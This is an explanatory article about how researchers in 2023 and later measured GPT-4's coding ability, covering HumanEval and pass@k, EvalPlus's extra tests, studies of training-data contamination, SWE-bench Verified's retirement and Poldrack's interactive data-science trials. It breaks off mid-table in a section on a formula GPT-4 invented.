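# What the first experiments with GPT-4 as a programming assistant measured

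## GPT-4 in 2023 and the first people to test it on code

GPT-4 was a large language model, a program that produces text, including computer code, in response to text. The American company OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. Within weeks researchers were asking it to write short functions, analyse data, repair broken programs and clean up untidy files. Some counted the programs that passed a set of tests, some counted the problems a person solved with the model's help, and others measured how tidy the code was, regardless of whether it worked. A score of 70 per cent could therefore mean something different in each experiment.

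OpenAI gave people good reason to test GPT-4 when it warned in its launch post that the model could be "confidently wrong" and sometimes put security holes into the code it wrote.

### How a language model writes code

A prompt is the text that a person or program sends to a language model. GPT-4 answered a prompt by extending it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI first trained the model to predict the next token in a document, using internet and licensed text. To answer a prompt, the model calculated how likely each possible next token was, and the software around it picked one and added it to the text. These steps repeated with the longer text until the answer was complete, and none of them ran the code being written. The choice of token usually involved some chance, so the same prompt could produce different code on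 a second try.

A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant, because a question can have many plausible continuations and a helpful answer is only one of them. OpenAI therefore added a second round of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of replies to steer a model towards the kind users want. OpenAI reported that this round changed how the model replied but did not raise its exam performance, which came mainly from the first round. The data for the first round included "correct and incorrect solutions to math problems", and public code likewise contains both correct and incorrect work.

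Suppose the prompt is "Write a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers, with a test." A reply might look like this invented one:

```python
def median(numbers):
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    middle = len(ordered) // 2
    return ordered[middle]

def test_median():
    assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
```

The function sorts the list and returns the item in the middle. The last two lines are a unit test, a short program that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the output. The function passes this test because it returns the right median, 2, for the list 3, 1, 2. But it doesn't correctly handle lists with an even number of items, where the median is the average of the two middle values. For the list 4, 1, 3, 2, it returns 3 instead of 2.5, so a unit test with that list would have caught the mistake.

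A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, used to test different models on the same problems. The standard benchmark for code in 2023 was HumanEval, which OpenAI had published in 2021. It consists of 164 short Python functions to write, each with its own unit tests.

The median function uses only parts of Python that have stayed the same for many years, but a lot of other code goes out of date. In April 2023, version 2.0 of pandas, a popular Python library for tables of data, removed a common command for adding rows. Its developers had begun warning users against the command in early 2022. GPT-4's main training data ended in September 2021, so nearly all the pandas code in it dated from when the command was still normal. A program that used the command would stop with an error with pandas 2.0.

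OpenAI noted that both rounds of training had also used a small amount of data from after the cutoff. It published no details of how it had built the dataset, so outside researchers could not look up whether a test problem and its solution had been in the training text, and the cutoff date was their best clue.

### Two ways to reach the model

Most people first used GPT-4 through ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat service. They typed a prompt, copied the code from the reply into a file on their own computer and ran it. If it failed, they could paste in the error message and ask for a correction. Access required a paid ChatGPT Plus subscription, and OpenAI limited how many messages subscribers could send because it expected to be "severely capacity constrained". OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record that the company doubled the cap to 40 messages every three hours in July 2023. Even at that rate, entering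 each HumanEval problem once by hand would have taken at least twelve hours, not counting any requests for corrections.

The chat window also had fewer tools in the spring of 2023 than it did later. In March, OpenAI announced a code interpreter that let ChatGPT run Python, but only people from a waiting list could use it at first. Plus subscribers in general got it in July. Subscribers got web browsing in May, lost it in July and got it back in September. For most people who tested GPT-4 in the first few months, the model could not run its own programs or look up a library's current manual, so they did both themselves.

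The other route was the API, or application programming interface, which lets a program send prompts and collect the replies. Experiments with hundreds or thousands of prompts need this automation. OpenAI charged 3 cents per thousand tokens of prompt and 6 cents per thousand tokens of reply. At a guess of 200 tokens for each prompt and 300 for each answer, one pass through HumanEval would have cost only about four dollars.

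Developers had to join a waiting list for the GPT-4 API, and OpenAI began inviting a few of them on the day of release. Researchers who studied AI's effects on society or its alignment could apply separately for subsidised access. In July, OpenAI opened the API to all existing customers with a record of successful payments. It wrote in the announcement, *GPT-4 API general availability*, that millions of developers had requested access since March.

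The API also let researchers use the same version of GPT-4 throughout an experiment. OpenAI planned to keep updating the model, and a request for "gpt-4" would go to whichever version the company currently recommended. Researchers could instead request "gpt-4-0314", the version of 14 March. OpenAI described no such option for chat users in its launch post.

### Codex and Copilot

Language models were used for programming before GPT-4. In 2021 *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, by Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, presented Codex, a GPT model with extra training on public code, and introduced HumanEval. (OpenAI now uses the name Codex for a coding agent.) The same year GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, released GitHub Copilot, which used Codex to suggest the next lines while a programmer typed.

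Teachers quickly noticed that language models could solve programming exercises. In *The Robots Are Coming* (2022), James Finnie-Ansley and colleagues gave Codex questions from first-year programming exams and compared its marks with those of students. *AI-Assisted Coding*, by Poldrack, Lu and Beguš (2023), cited that work for the view that current models easily completed most of the problem sets in introductory courses. People who wanted to learn something new about GPT-4 therefore had to give it larger or different tasks.

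### The early studies and what they asked

OpenAI's technical report, released with the model, compared GPT-4 with earlier systems on standard benchmarks and with human candidates on professional and school exams. For programming, it used HumanEval, problems from the practice site LeetCode and a rating from the contest site Codeforces. OpenAI also used HumanEval to test whether the results of much smaller models could predict GPT-4's pass rate before its training had finished.

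Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research worked with an early version of GPT-4 before its release. Their March 2023 paper, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, examined whether GPT-4's abilities were broad enough to count as an early, incomplete form of general intelligence, and coding was only one part of the evidence.

In an April 2023 paper, Russell Poldrack, a psychologist at Stanford, and the Berkeley linguists Thomas Lu and Gašper Beguš asked how much effort a researcher with little skill in writing prompts would need to get working code out of GPT-4, whether the model could improve the quality of existing code, and whether it could write tests for its own programs. They meant the work to be more qualitative than the benchmark studies. One of their prompts, for an animation of scrolling text, came from a talk by Bubeck.

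Two later papers compared GPT-4 with its predecessor, GPT-3.5. In *Unmasking the Giant* (July 2023), Sayed Erfan Arefin and colleagues examined how often the models solved Python problems about algorithms and data structures, how good the code was, what went wrong when it failed, and whether the models might have memorised some of the answers. In *OpenAI's GPT4 as Coding Assistant* (September 2023), Lefteris Moussiades and George Zografos tested how well the models answered questions that come up during development, wrote reliable code, and helped with debugging.

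### Tests, people and the form of the code

Three kinds of experiment recur in this work. The simplest to describe is automatic scoring on a fixed set of problems, as with HumanEval. A script sends each problem to the model, runs the returned code against unit tests and records a pass or a fail. The scoring requires no human judgment, and another laboratory can run a different model through the same procedure and compare the two results. But code can pass the tests and still be wrong, as the faulty median function shows. The problems also have to be small and self-contained enough for a few tests to check the solution, which excludes much of a programmer's work.

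In other experiments, a person worked with the model and judged the outcome. Poldrack and colleagues used 32 data-science prompts, all written by Poldrack, and opened a new chat for each. The person at the keyboard examined the code and sent further prompts to fix any problems, giving up after about five minutes without success. This is much closer to how people actually used ChatGPT, but the number of successes depended on the person as well as the model. Someone more patient, or quicker to spot a bug, would probably have reached a different number with the same GPT-4. Poldrack and colleagues called these results "primarily qualitative and subjective".

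The remaining approach is to measure the form of the code, including its length, the number of comments, the number of separate paths through it, and the number of warnings from a linter, a tool that checks code for style and simple errors without running it. Poldrack and colleagues sent Python files from GitHub to GPT-4 through the API, asked for a cleaner version of each, and compared such measurements before and after. A computer can take these measurements on hundreds of files in moments, but code can do well on them and still give wrong answers. Poldrack and colleagues stressed that their comparison did not assess whether the code was accurate.

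In another of their experiments, GPT-4 wrote both the programs and the unit tests for them. The scoring was automatic, but the tests were not fixed in advance, and a test could fail because of an error in the program, the test or both.

### The end of GPT-4

The model used in all these studies is no longer available. On 10 April 2025 OpenAI announced that a newer model, GPT-4o, would fully replace GPT-4 in ChatGPT on 30 April. The model removed that day may not have been the one released in March 2023. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Sunsetting GPT‑4 in ChatGPT (not in API)*, one commenter claimed that ChatGPT had dropped the original by November 2023 and had been running a later variant, GPT-4 Turbo, under the old name. OpenAI wrote only "GPT-4" in its notice, so the notice neither confirms nor refutes this claim.

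GPT-4 lasted longer in the API. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's page of model retirements, lists 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-4-0314, the version that careful experimenters could pin. In April 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove a June 2023 version, along with the plain name "gpt-4", on 23 October, and suggested GPT-5.6 Sol as a substitute. The removal reportedly went ahead on that date. OpenAI's November list of upcoming shutdowns no longer included GPT-4, which is consistent with the removal but doesn't confirm it. OpenAI says developers can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown. Without such an arrangement, anyone repeating one of the 2023 experiments has to use a different model.

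## Correct answers to short programming problems, old and new

### Functional correctness and HumanEval

Marking generated code by its resemblance to a reference solution works badly, because two programs can look very different and do the same job. Researchers often did it anyway, with formulas such as BLEU, a measure of overlapping phrases that came from machine translation. When Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) scored Codex's programs with BLEU in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrong programs often got higher marks than right ones. Chen and colleagues argued for functional correctness, which means that code gives the required outputs on a set of tests. They pointed out that programmers already judge each other's work this way, since new code usually has to pass unit tests before it joins a project.

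A HumanEval problem consists of the first line of a Python function and a short description of its task, usually with examples. The model does not see the tests. Li and Murr (2024), in *HumanEval on LLMs Revisted in Late 2023*, print one problem in full. The function takes two positive whole numbers and has to return the even digits between them in ascending order. For 2 and 8 the answer is 2, 4, 6, 8. For 10 and 14 it is an empty list, because no digit is larger than 9. "Digits" is easy to misread as "numbers", and the example answer that Li and Murr print under the problem makes this mistake by returning every even number in the range. For 2 and 10 it therefore includes 10 and fails the first test.

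Chen and colleagues wrote all 164 problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, which already held solutions to many published exercises. They supplied an average of 7.7 tests per problem. The problems vary a lot in difficulty. Codex's chance of writing a correct program was 90 per cent for adding one to every number in a list, 17 per cent for summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.5 per cent for undoing a simple code that rotates letters in groups of three.

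### One answer or several

A model can write a different program each time, so a reported score also has to include the number of tries allowed. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independently generated answers passes all the tests. Codex solved 28.8 per cent of HumanEval with one answer per problem and 70.2 per cent with a hundred.

To estimate pass@k for one problem, Chen and colleagues had the model write n answers, with n at least as large as k, and counted the number c that passed. Then they calculated

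pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible choices that contain only failures. The benchmark score is the average of the result over all the problems.

Suppose a model writes ten answers and three pass. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five of the ten, and C(7, 5) = 21 of these contain no correct answer. The estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917. A shortcut that treats 3 in 10 as the model's success rate, and subtracts the chance of five failures in a row from 1, gives a lower figure, 1 − 0.7^5 = 0.832.

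The shortcut's estimates are too low on average because the experimenter has to estimate the model's true success rate from one batch of answers. If the true rate were known to be exactly 30 per cent, the shortcut would correctly give 0.832. But a model with that rate will get one answer right in some batches of ten and five in others, and the shortcut's estimate falls further below 0.832 on the poor batches than it rises above it on the good ones. Over all possible batches it averages about 0.76. The formula above gives estimates that are too high for some batches, including the one with three correct answers, and too low for others, but they average exactly 0.832, so statisticians call it unbiased.

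For k = 1, the formula reduces to c/n, the share of correct answers. Most of the GPT-4 scores from 2023 are pass@1, often calculated from a single answer to each problem.

Scores for larger k need careful interpretation, because someone has to find the working answer among the k. Chen and colleagues tested Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct standalone functions. Given a hundred attempts at each problem, it produced at least one correct answer for 77.5 per cent of the problems. A programmer who has no tests yet would have to choose among those answers without them. When Chen and colleagues did this by taking the answer to which the model gave the highest average probability, that answer was correct for 44.5 per cent of the problems.

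### OpenAI's scores in March 2023

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 solved 67.0 per cent of the HumanEval problems, against 48.1 per cent for GPT-3.5. The best earlier result it listed was 65.8 per cent, from a method in which GPT-3.5 wrote tests to help choose among its own programs. OpenAI tested the base model of GPT-4, which had gone through only the first round of training and was never available in ChatGPT.

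People who tested the released versions got higher scores. Li and Murr measured 82.7 per cent for the June 2023 version and 85.7 per cent for a November 2023 preview, and another group got 88.4 per cent. The second round of training may account for part of the difference, since a base model has had little practice in following requests. But the experimenters also used different prompts and settings, and scores can vary between runs of the same version. With ten answers per problem, the November preview solved all but three of the 164 problems, so within a year of GPT-4's release HumanEval had little room left to measure improvement.

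OpenAI also tested GPT-4 on interview-practice problems from LeetCode, where it did far worse on anything above the easiest level. Microsoft's "Sparks" paper reports a similar test on 100 LeetCode problems posted online after the model finished training. Hou and Ji (2024), in *Comparing large language models and human programmers for generating programming code*, give that paper's results for one attempt and for five.

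| Model and test | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, OpenAI's test | 12 of 41 (29%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 0 of 45 (0%) |
| GPT-4, OpenAI's test | 31 of 41 (76%) | 21 of 80 (26%) | 3 of 45 (7%) |
| GPT-4, "Sparks", one attempt (from Hou and Ji) | 68.2% | 40% | 10.7% |
| GPT-4, "Sparks", five attempts (from Hou and Ji) | 86.2% | 60% | 14.3% |

The two teams used different problems, so the gap between their results on medium problems, 26 and 40 per cent, may have little to do with the model. Both found that the share of correct answers fell steeply from easy to hard problems. Four extra attempts helped a good deal on medium problems but hardly at all on hard ones.

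OpenAI's last coding figure was a Codeforces rating of 392, which put GPT-4 below the 5th percentile of contestants. Codeforces uses Elo ratings, as chess does, so contestants gain or lose points depending on whether they do better or worse than expected. OpenAI took ten recent contests of about six problems each and gave the model ten attempts at each problem. It then adjusted the rating repeatedly, as if the model kept entering the same contest with the same result, until the rating settled. In about half of these simulations the model had solved nothing, which produced a rating of 0. GPT-4's best single contest gave a rating of about 1300. The 392 is therefore an average of many zeros and some much higher ratings.

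### Wrong programs that passed the tests

When a problem has only seven or eight tests, a wrong program can pass them all. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, measured how often this happened by writing far more tests. Their system, EvalPlus, gave ChatGPT a correct solution to each HumanEval problem and prompted it for about 30 difficult inputs. It then made small random changes to those inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or deleting an item from a list, to produce about a thousand more. Finally, it ran the correct solution and the model's program on the same inputs and compared the outputs. The enlarged benchmark, HumanEval+, averages 764 tests per problem.

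GPT-4's score fell from 88.4 to 76.2 per cent, or from 145 to 125 of the 164 problems, so about one in seven of the programs that had counted as correct were wrong.

Liu and colleagues' example of such a program came from ChatGPT, which they tested separately from GPT-4. Problem 58 asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. The following function, written here for illustration, contains the same mistake:

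```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The second line does everything the problem requires. The third turns the sorted list into a set, a Python collection that drops duplicates but doesn't keep its items in order, and then back into a list. HumanEval's tests used lists whose common elements were 2 and 3, or 2, 3 and 4, which happen to come out of a set in the right order. Python places whole numbers in a small set according to their remainder after division by eight. The number 8 has remainder 0, so it comes out first. EvalPlus used the list 6, 8, 1 for both inputs. The correct answer is 1, 6, 8, but code like this returns 8, 1, 6.

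Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of the reference solutions, 11 per cent of the benchmark. Ten had faulty logic, five failed on unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One of the 18 was meant to check whether a date is valid. For months with 30 days, it used a condition of the form "the month is April, June, September or November and the day is below 1 or above 30". Python groups "and" before "or", so the function rejected the 31st of every month. None of the original tests used such a date. Liu and colleagues rewrote all the reference solutions before using them to judge other code.

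A description can also be too vague to settle what a function should do with an odd input, and code that handles the input differently from what the test writer expected will fail unfairly. To limit this, Liu and colleagues wrote explicit rules about permitted inputs for 83 of the problems and discarded tests that broke them. The choice of tests mattered more than the number. With a reduced set of about 16 tests per problem, picked partly because they had exposed other models' errors, GPT-4 scored 78.0 per cent, close to its result with 764.

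The extra tests also changed the rankings. Two openly available models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, did no better than ChatGPT on the original benchmark, but both beat it on HumanEval+, the larger version. Researchers still use HumanEval+. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports pass@1 on it for all its experiments.

### Could GPT-4 have seen the answers?

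More tests can show that a program is wrong, but not whether the model worked out a correct program or had seen it in training. The presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data is called contamination. It could help the model even without word-for-word repetition of a stored solution, just as reading several discussions of a puzzle helps a student solve it.

Doubts about GPT-4's correct answers arose within days of its release. Horace He, who had helped build an earlier coding benchmark, tried some of the easiest problems on Codeforces and reported that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. Twenty problems is a tiny sample, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

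In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (AI Snake Oil, 2023), Princeton computer science professor Arvind Narayanan and doctoral candidate Sayash Kapoor wrote that OpenAI might have tested GPT-4 on its training data, which would break machine learning's cardinal rule. They thought a bigger problem was that exams for people are poor tests of language models, because people and models solve problems in different ways. Interview puzzles are useful to employers because people who can solve them can usually do other things the job needs, but nobody had shown that this was true of GPT-4.

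OpenAI had looked for contamination and published its findings in the technical report. It stripped the spaces and symbols from each test question, picked three random stretches of 50 characters, and searched the training data for them, flagging the question if any of them matched. It then recalculated the score without the flagged questions. It flagged none of the LeetCode or Codeforces problems but 25 per cent of HumanEval, even though Chen and colleagues had taken care to write new problems. Without the flagged problems, GPT-4's HumanEval score was 65.58 per cent instead of 67.0. These figures imply a pass rate of about 71 per cent on the flagged problems, slightly higher than on the rest.

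This does address the charge for HumanEval, but the method has gaps, several of which OpenAI listed. A small change in wording can hide a match. The search covered only the questions, and OpenAI did not check the data from the second round of training. For code, the most important gap is that the search left out the answers, because programmers often post a solution to a puzzle without including the question, and a search for the question's text would not find it.

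### 723 problems and one date

In *Unmasking the giant*, Arefin, Heya and colleagues (2023) divided 723 LeetCode problems into old and new at GPT-4's training cutoff of September 2021. They pasted each problem into ChatGPT by hand so they could spot replies that broke off early, then submitted the resulting Python program to LeetCode, which ran its own tests. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each got one try at every problem. For comparison, Arefin and colleagues recorded LeetCode's human acceptance rate, the share of all users' submissions that had passed.

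On algorithm problems, the largest group, GPT-4 solved 66.8 per cent of the old ones and 23.1 per cent of the new ones, a drop of 43.7 percentage points. The human acceptance rate fell by 5.4 points, from 49.4 to 44.0 per cent. The pattern was similar for data structure problems, where GPT-4's rate fell from 63.0 to 29.3 per cent and the human rate from 54.8 to 44.8. On the much smaller set of string problems, GPT-4's rate fell by 22.6 points while the human rate rose by about 4.

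Contamination may not explain all 38.3 points, because the newer problems might also be harder. LeetCode's difficulty labels allow a partial check on this.

| Algorithm problems | GPT-4, old | GPT-4, new | Human acceptance, old | Human acceptance, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 96.4% | 58.3% | 58.9% | 56.0% |
| Medium | 75.2% | 30.3% | 51.2% | 44.9% |
| Hard | 45.2% | 5.1% | 43.8% | 40.2% |
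| All | 66.8% | 23.1% | 49.4% | 44.0% |

GPT-4's success rate was between 38 and 45 percentage points lower on the new problems than on the old ones at every difficulty level, so a larger share of hard problems in the new set can't explain the drop. Arefin and colleagues' percentages imply that they had 262 old algorithm problems and 160 new ones, with almost the same mix of levels. If GPT-4 had kept its old success rate at each level, it would have solved 65.7 per cent of the new problems, about one point less than its overall rate on the old ones.

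LeetCode's labels are broad, however, and a medium problem from 2022 could be harder than one from 2018. The small fall in human acceptance suggests that any such change was modest, but GPT-4's success rate is more sensitive to difficulty. Between easy and hard problems, it fell by more than 50 points in both the old and the new set, while human acceptance fell by only about 15, a ratio of roughly 3.4. If the same ratio holds between old and new problems, the 5.4-point fall in human acceptance corresponds to a fall of about 18 points for GPT-4. This rough calculation suggests that harder problems could explain about 18 of the 43.7 points GPT-4 lost, and that the other 25 or so had another cause.

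The human acceptance rates are also unreliable because they cover every submission ever made, and as Hou and Ji point out, many of these may be copies of published solutions. Solutions to old problems have had longer to spread. If copying raised human acceptance mainly on old problems, it exaggerated the human fall, and the real gap between GPT-4 and people is wider than 38 points. But if users copied more on recent problems, or if the people who tackled those problems were better programmers, the human rate could understate the extra difficulty. The available data can't show which happened, but copying would have to be very heavily concentrated on new problems to account for most of the gap.

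In a smaller LeetCode test, Hou and Ji also found that GPT-4 solved every problem from before the cutoff within five attempts, but significantly fewer of the later ones.

### Questions without their examples

In a second experiment, Arefin and colleagues tried to detect memorisation more directly by giving the models only the rules of 673 LeetCode problems. They left out the worked examples and the constraints on the size of the input, which LeetCode normally includes. This should reduce a model's accuracy if it has to work out the answers, but might not if it recognises the problems.

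One of their questions shows what is lost when the examples and constraints are left out. Someone has several projects, each with a number of milestones. Every week they must finish exactly one milestone, but they can't work on the same project two weeks in a row. The task is to find the greatest number of weeks they can keep going. With milestone counts of 1, 2 and 3, the answer is 6, the total number of milestones. With 5, 2 and 1, it is only 7, because finishing the last milestone of the largest project would break the rule. A programmer who has not seen the second example can easily miss that some work may stay unfinished. Under the constraints, a project can have up to a billion milestones, which rules out any program that simulates the weeks one by one.

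On the old problems, both models did about as well without the examples and constraints as with them. Their scores were also above the human acceptance rate, although the people had seen the full questions. Arefin and colleagues suggested that the models might have either memorised the problems or learned enough about similar puzzles to work out what was missing.

The new problems helped to separate the two explanations. The models still solved between 10 and 19 per cent of the incomplete new problems, which they could hardly have memorised, so they could fill in gaps at least sometimes. Arefin and colleagues concluded that both explanations were probably partly true.

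Their results support a slightly stronger conclusion, that GPT-4 was probably familiar with the old problems. It solved about 26 per cent of the new problems when the questions were complete and at most 19 per cent when they were incomplete. Without the examples and constraints, it apparently lost at least a quarter of its successes on new problems and almost none on old ones. If GPT-4 had only been good at filling gaps, the loss should have been similar for both. The two experiments did not use identical sets of problems, however, and old LeetCode problems may be closer to standard textbook exercises, which are easier to reconstruct from a partial description. The results also do not show that GPT-4 recited stored solutions.

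### Popular problems on GitHub

Problems from before and after GPT-4's training cutoff may differ in many ways. In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) also compared contest problems by how often they appear on GitHub. If exposure in training helped GPT-4, it should have done better on the widely posted problems, but only among those from before the cutoff. A problem from 2022 could be just as widely posted by 2023 without having been in the training data.

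The researchers collected Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023, 6,738 from before GPT-4's training cutoff and 1,378 from after it, and counted how often public GitHub projects mentioned each one. Then they asked the March 2023 version of GPT-4 for one program per problem and recorded the share of test cases each program passed. They used regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors, to compare popular and obscure problems of equal difficulty.

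For the older problems, each step up on a logarithmic scale of GitHub mentions raised the odds of passing a test case by 4.5 per cent. For the newer ones, the estimated effect was zero, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.4 to +1.4 per cent. That interval excludes an effect of 4.5 per cent, so the smaller number of new problems doesn't explain why the link disappeared.

They repeated the analysis on Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles with a single answer, usually a number. GPT-4 had to give the answer directly without writing a program, and a bare number is easy to memorise but hard to guess. Popularity mattered much more here. For puzzles from before the cutoff, each step up in popularity raised the odds of a correct answer by 47.8 per cent. GPT-4 got none of the 70 or so newer puzzles right, so the effect of popularity could not be analysed for them.

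This is the best evidence of contamination from the period, since a general rise in difficulty would not make popularity stop mattering. However, Roberts and colleagues could not rule out a hidden factor that affects both a problem's popularity and GPT-4's success. They also found that popularity made no difference to whether the models could give a problem's title from its number, though one might expect it to if GPT-4 had memorized whole web pages. The effect was also small, at 4.5 per cent per step, and difficulty mattered far more on both sides of the cutoff.

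OpenAI's finding of no contamination on Codeforces doesn't contradict the results of Roberts and colleagues, because OpenAI checked problems from ten recent contests, while they studied thirteen years of problems. GPT-4's poor rating of 392 may reflect its ability at contest problems in 2023 better than its success on old ones does.

### Newer models and the end of SWE-bench Verified

Later models have also done worse on problems from after their own cutoffs, though by less. On the contest problems in *ELABORATION* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo fell from 42.6 to 35.7 per cent and GPT-4o from 54.0 to 41.8. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model that reasons at length before it answers, fell from 74.1 to 64.7. *ELABORATION* used different problems from Arefin and colleagues, so the smaller falls don't prove that newer models depend less on what was in their training data.

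Using only recent problems is now a common precaution, but it becomes less effective as newer models are trained. *AlgoSkill* (2026) uses 40 contest problems published after 1 August 2024. The oldest model tested, Llama 3.1 8B, could not have seen them in training, because its training data ended in December 2023. The newer models may have trained on them, and according to the paper, their much higher scores could reflect both greater ability and this exposure.

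The same problems later affected SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of much more realistic tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024. It consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the research group Epoch AI. Each task starts from a GitHub issue, typically a user's bug report. The model has to change the project's code to fix the problem, and unit tests check whether it has. For about a year and a half, AI companies routinely quoted their scores on the benchmark when they released a model.

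In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop using SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the tasks and their fixes were public and that models had trained on some of them. Many of the tests were also too strict, the opposite of HumanEval's weakness. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. It audited 27.6 per cent of the benchmark, about 138 tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of those tasks had tests that rejected working solutions.

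That comes to at least 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. The two faults also make each other worse, because when a test accepts only one way of fixing a bug, a model that has seen the original fix has an advantage over one that finds a different fix that works equally well. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore reflect better memory of the original fixes. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. Epoch AI still lists SWE-bench Verified but labels it "Flawed".

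## Working code after a conversation with a person

People who used GPT-4 in ChatGPT could tell it what was wrong with its last program, which a pass@k test does not allow. Each new reply depended on everything earlier in the chat.

One way to score such a conversation is to count the prompts a person needs before judging that the code works. The count is 1 if the first reply is good enough and 3 if the person has to ask for two corrections. It roughly measures the user's effort, which pass@k leaves out. Solving a problem within eight prompts also differs from solving it under pass@8, where the model gets no feedback from a person between attempts.

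### Thirty-two problems and one judge

Poldrack and colleagues used this count in the first of their three experiments, which had 32 data-science problems and a limit of about five minutes for each. Poldrack worked through the problems by hand because he did not yet have access to the GPT-4 API. In *Coding with AI*, a 2025 chapter of *Better Code, Better Science*, he recalls that this took him several hours.

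Many of the problems resembled a research psychologist's everyday work, such as sorting 1,000 abstracts on "cognitive control" into topics, smoothing a brain image, or analysing response times from a set of files. The programs had a median length of 69 lines and ranged from 31 to 161, much longer than a typical HumanEval function. In the slides for a later talk, Poldrack and colleagues define success as code that ran without errors and gave a result Poldrack judged "reasonably close" to the intended one.

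In one of the immediate successes, Poldrack asked for a demonstration of overfitting, which happens when a statistical model fits the accidental details of its training data. The program had to fit a straight line, a second-order curve and a ninth-order curve to 32 random points, then test all three on new points. The ninth-order curve had the smallest error on the training points (0.51, against 0.59 for the other two) but the largest on the new points (0.97, against 0.74 and 0.72). A statistician would expect this pattern, so Poldrack could tell from the output that the program was probably right.

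The paper's appendix lists every problem with the number of prompts it took.

| Prompts needed | Problems | Running total | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 (37.5%) | Draw an image in text characters |
| 2 | 4 | 16 (50.0%) | Rate the sentiment and complexity of an English text |
| 3 | 3 | 19 (59.4%) | Turn a Markdown document into a PDF with a header image |
| 4 | 2 | 21 (65.6%) | Add t statistics and p-values to a regression class |
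| 7 | 1 | 22 (68.8%) | Find researchers' email addresses on their institutions' websites |
| 8 | 1 | 23 (71.9%) | Measure the complexity of every Python file in a folder |
| Abandoned | 9 | | Plot monthly maximum temperatures in Palo Alto, 1960–2000 |

After a conversation with a person, GPT-4 produced working code for 23 of 32 tasks, or 72 per cent. Most of the improvement came early, since the first three follow-up prompts raised the total from 12 to 21.

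Poldrack gave some problems more prompts than others. According to the slides, he sent one to four extra prompts for the problems he abandoned, or at most five in all, while two of the successes took seven and eight prompts. With a limit of five prompts per problem, the score would have been 21 of 32, or 66 per cent. If he had sent at least eight before abandoning a problem, some of the nine failures might have become successes.

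### Old libraries, wrong labels and unexplained failures

When the first program did not work, the cause was often an outdated function or dataset from a Python library, as one would expect from GPT-4's training cutoff. The slides list other common faults: GPT-4 sometimes confused data types, for example by treating a list as a dictionary (which stores values under names), called nonexistent packages and methods, or chose a statistical method that did not suit the data.

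Outdated knowledge also caused at least one of the nine outright failures. Poldrack wanted a small transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-4, but GPT-4 could not produce a version that worked with the current release of PyTorch, a popular library for building such networks. The Palo Alto temperature plot failed because the program requested records from the US weather agency NOAA under the wrong labels, and Poldrack could not easily find the right ones. Another failure came from a system problem with a required library, so GPT-4 may not have caused it.

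In other cases, Poldrack did not look deeply enough to find out what was wrong. The abandoned problems were not all difficult. One asked for a plot of the logistic map, a one-line formula that appears in many introductions to chaos theory.

### A formula that GPT-4 made up

Problem 4 concerned the drift diffusion model, a standard account of how people choose quickly between two options, such as when deciding whether a string of letters is a word. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches the boundary for one of the two answers. Chávez De la Peña and Vandekerckhove (2025), in *An EZ Bayesian hierarchical drift diffusion model for response time and accuracy*, explain its three main quantities. The drift rate is the average speed at which evidence builds up, and reflects the person's ability at the task. The boundary separation is the distance between the two boundaries,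 and reflects caution because a larger distance makes answers slower but more accurate. The nondecision time is the time taken by everything else, such as taking in the letters and pressing a button.

Fitting the full model to data takes specialist knowledge and a lot of computation. The EZ-diffusion method, which dates from 2007, needs neither. It calculates the three quantities from the share of correct answers and the mean and variance of the response times for those answers. It uses a closed-form solution, meaning formulas that give the result directly.

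Poldrack asked GPT-4 to simulate 1,000 choices and then estimate the model's parameters with the EZ method. The first program searched for the best values by numerical optimisation, which the EZ method makes unnecessary. Poldrack then asked for the closed-form solution from the original paper, but GPT-4 supplied formulas of its own.

In the table below, P is the share of correct answers, M and V are the mean and variance of the response times, L is the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P), and s is a scaling constant that researchers usually set to 0.1.

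| Quantity | Published method | GPT-4's code |
|---|---|---|
| Drift rate, v | sign(P − ½) · s · [L(LP² − LP + P − ½) / V]^(1/4) | √π · [4P(1 − P) / (V/M² − 1)]^(1/4) |
| Boundary separation, a | s²L / v | M(1 − 2P)v / [4P(1 − P)] |
| Starting point | a/2, by assumption | a/2 |
| Nondecision time | M − (a/2v) · (1 − e^(−va/s²)) / (1 + e^(−va/s²)) | not requested |

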